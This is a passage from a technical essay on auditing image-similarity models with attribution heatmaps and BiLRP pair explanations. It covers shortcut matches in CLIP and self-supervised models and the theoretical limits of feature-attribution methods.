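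Kauffmann and colleagues did not run per-input maps on the similarity score, but they came close. They applied ordinary LRP to the classifier, and the heatmaps showed that it relied heavily on the annotations. They also point out that the classifier's output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images $x_n$, plus a constant $\theta$:

$$f(x)=\sum_n \alpha_n\,\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_n)+\theta$$

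The paper doesn't take this step, but it follows that the classifier's heatmap is the same weighted sum of similarity heatmaps, each with one training image held fixed. This requires using the same LRP rules in the encoder for both kinds of heatmap and the basic rule for the final sum. If the annotation were zero in every similarity heatmap, it would also be zero in the classifier's. At least some similarity heatmaps must therefore give the annotation a nonzero value, though we can't tell whether it would stand out in a particular pair.

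The researchers also averaged the classifier's heatmaps within each group of images. Annotations in the upper right corner consistently counted as evidence against COVID-19. Most of the negative class consisted of NIH images. The GitHub negatives carried different annotations from these, so the classifier often mistook them for positive cases.

Kauffmann and colleagues consider it an advantage that BiLRP needs neither the source of each image nor a particular classification task, but a heatmap of the similarity score doesn't need them either.

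### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined the general image models CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. The last two learn to give similar embeddings to altered crops of the same photograph. Using BiLRP, they found that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner of both. All three models matched photographs of people holding fish by the people in them.

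The researchers trained classifiers on these embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They then tested the classifiers on truck photographs with a logo added to every image, and on fish photographs that contained people, weighted to balance the classes. The table shows accuracy in percent, with an ordinary supervised network for comparison.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
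|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is convincing. Only CLIP lost much accuracy, and in 55% of its errors on the altered images, it mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck. Removing five groups of text-responsive features from an early layer brought its accuracy on images with logos back to 85.0%.

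The fish result is less clear, because SimCLR scored only 78.4% on photographs without people, about the same as with them. BarlowTwins fits the explanation better, because its score dropped from 81.1% without people to 75.6% with them.

Again, the shortcuts could be found without pairs. LRP heatmaps of the classifiers highlighted the logo for CLIP and the people for all three unsupervised models.

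The supervised network had a problem that can only be found by looking at pairs of features. BiLRP showed that the network matched parts of one truck with different parts of another, without distinguishing features such as wheels and roofs. Heatmaps would highlight the truck in both photographs and look reasonable. The mismatch seems to have done little harm, since the network's accuracy hardly changed when logos were added. A truck classifier can still be right when it confuses a wheel with a roof, but a model that compares tables has to tell different numbers apart.

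Another case in the paper shows that an auditor may need a different kind of feature rather than pairs. The researchers studied a detector that flags defective products by their pixel distance from normal examples. A pixel heatmap showed that part of its score came from irrelevant background. Splitting the score by frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail, showed that most of this part came from fine, noise-like detail. When a better resizing method removed that detail from the images, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

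### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

A heatmap can highlight a label without showing what will happen when the label changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that common heatmap methods can't reliably predict this without further assumptions about the model.

Integrated gradients can give a feature the same score in models that respond differently to a small change in that feature. For example, suppose three models each have one feature, with a reference input of 0 and an actual input of 2. The first model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The second model's output stays at 0 until an input of 1, reaches 1 at an input of 2 and keeps rising. The third model's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 1, falls to 1 at an input of 2 and keeps falling. Integrated gradients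 gives the feature a score of 1 in all three models, because each output is 1 higher at the actual input than at the reference. But if the feature increases slightly from 2, the first output stays the same, the second rises and the third falls.

The general theorem applies under three conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores sum to the change from the reference, and linear. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
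- The reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes we are asking about. A black image usually does.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways being compared near the input and to follow different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Rectifier networks of reasonable size can do this.

Suppose an auditor uses the heatmap to decide whether the output reacts to small changes in a watermark. Two worst-case probabilities describe how well this works: the chance of detecting a model that does react, and the chance of clearing one that doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the two add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin already reaches, with ½ for each.

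This describes the worst case, and trained networks might not reach it. But in experiments on three sets of small images, all five methods tested, including plain gradients, performed close to random guessing. The features in those experiments were single pixels, so an auditor looking at a whole printed label may have an easier task. In theory, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, as long as it exists.

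The theorem also covers heatmaps of a similarity score. In CLIP, for example, the score is an ordinary function of the image when the caption is held fixed, and a flexible image encoder can give that function the shapes the proof requires. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that the result challenges the guarantees of integrated gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for one score per feature, so it does not directly cover pair matrices. But the three models above show that integrated Jacobians have the same weakness, although the paper does not make this argument. Suppose each model is an image encoder with a single coordinate, the caption's embedding is 1, and the reference caption's is 0. The only pair score is then 1 × 1 = 1 in all three cases, but a slight change to the image affects the similarity differently in each. The same holds for larger inputs if the encoder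 sums one function per feature. Every pair score then depends only on the functions' values at the reference and at the input, so two models can have identical pair matrices and still respond in opposite ways to a slight change in the input.

Scoring larger groups of features might help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for group scores. A pair is a small group, but it's an open question whether that result helps when the two features come from different inputs.

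A heatmap can also highlight a region that isn't a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that gradients, LRP, SHAP and integrated gradients all give importance to *suppressor variables*, which are statistically unrelated to the answer but help the model use other features. For example, a model might subtract the brightness of the background from that of the lungs to correct for exposure. The background would get a nonzero score, and an auditor could mistake this sensible correction for a flaw. A linear encoder that makes the same correction can also give the background nonzero pair scores.

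Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model many times on changed inputs. For ten watermark pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to them, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. An auditor with a specific suspicion needs far fewer runs. To test the printed label's effect, we can erase it from one X-ray, then from both, and record the similarity each time. Kauffmann and colleagues' logo test was similar, and it gives stronger evidence of harm than any explanation of the original images.

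### Evidence from users

The examples above are the researchers' own readings of selected image pairs. Neither Eberle and colleagues nor Kauffmann and colleagues report a study in which other people used heatmaps and pair displays to look for a model's faults. Plummer and colleagues did run a user study, but it included no pair display and did not ask people to look for spurious matches.

A direct comparison of heatmaps and pair displays would need some models known to match images by an irrelevant object, such as a printed label, and others known to match the wrong parts of relevant objects, such as a wheel with a roof. Heatmaps should be enough to find the first fault, while pair displays should help with the second. Pair displays might also make the first fault harder to spot, because BiLRP pictures draw many lines between patches and leave out weak connections. A label that matches many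 regions weakly could disappear from such a picture even though its total in the heatmap is large.
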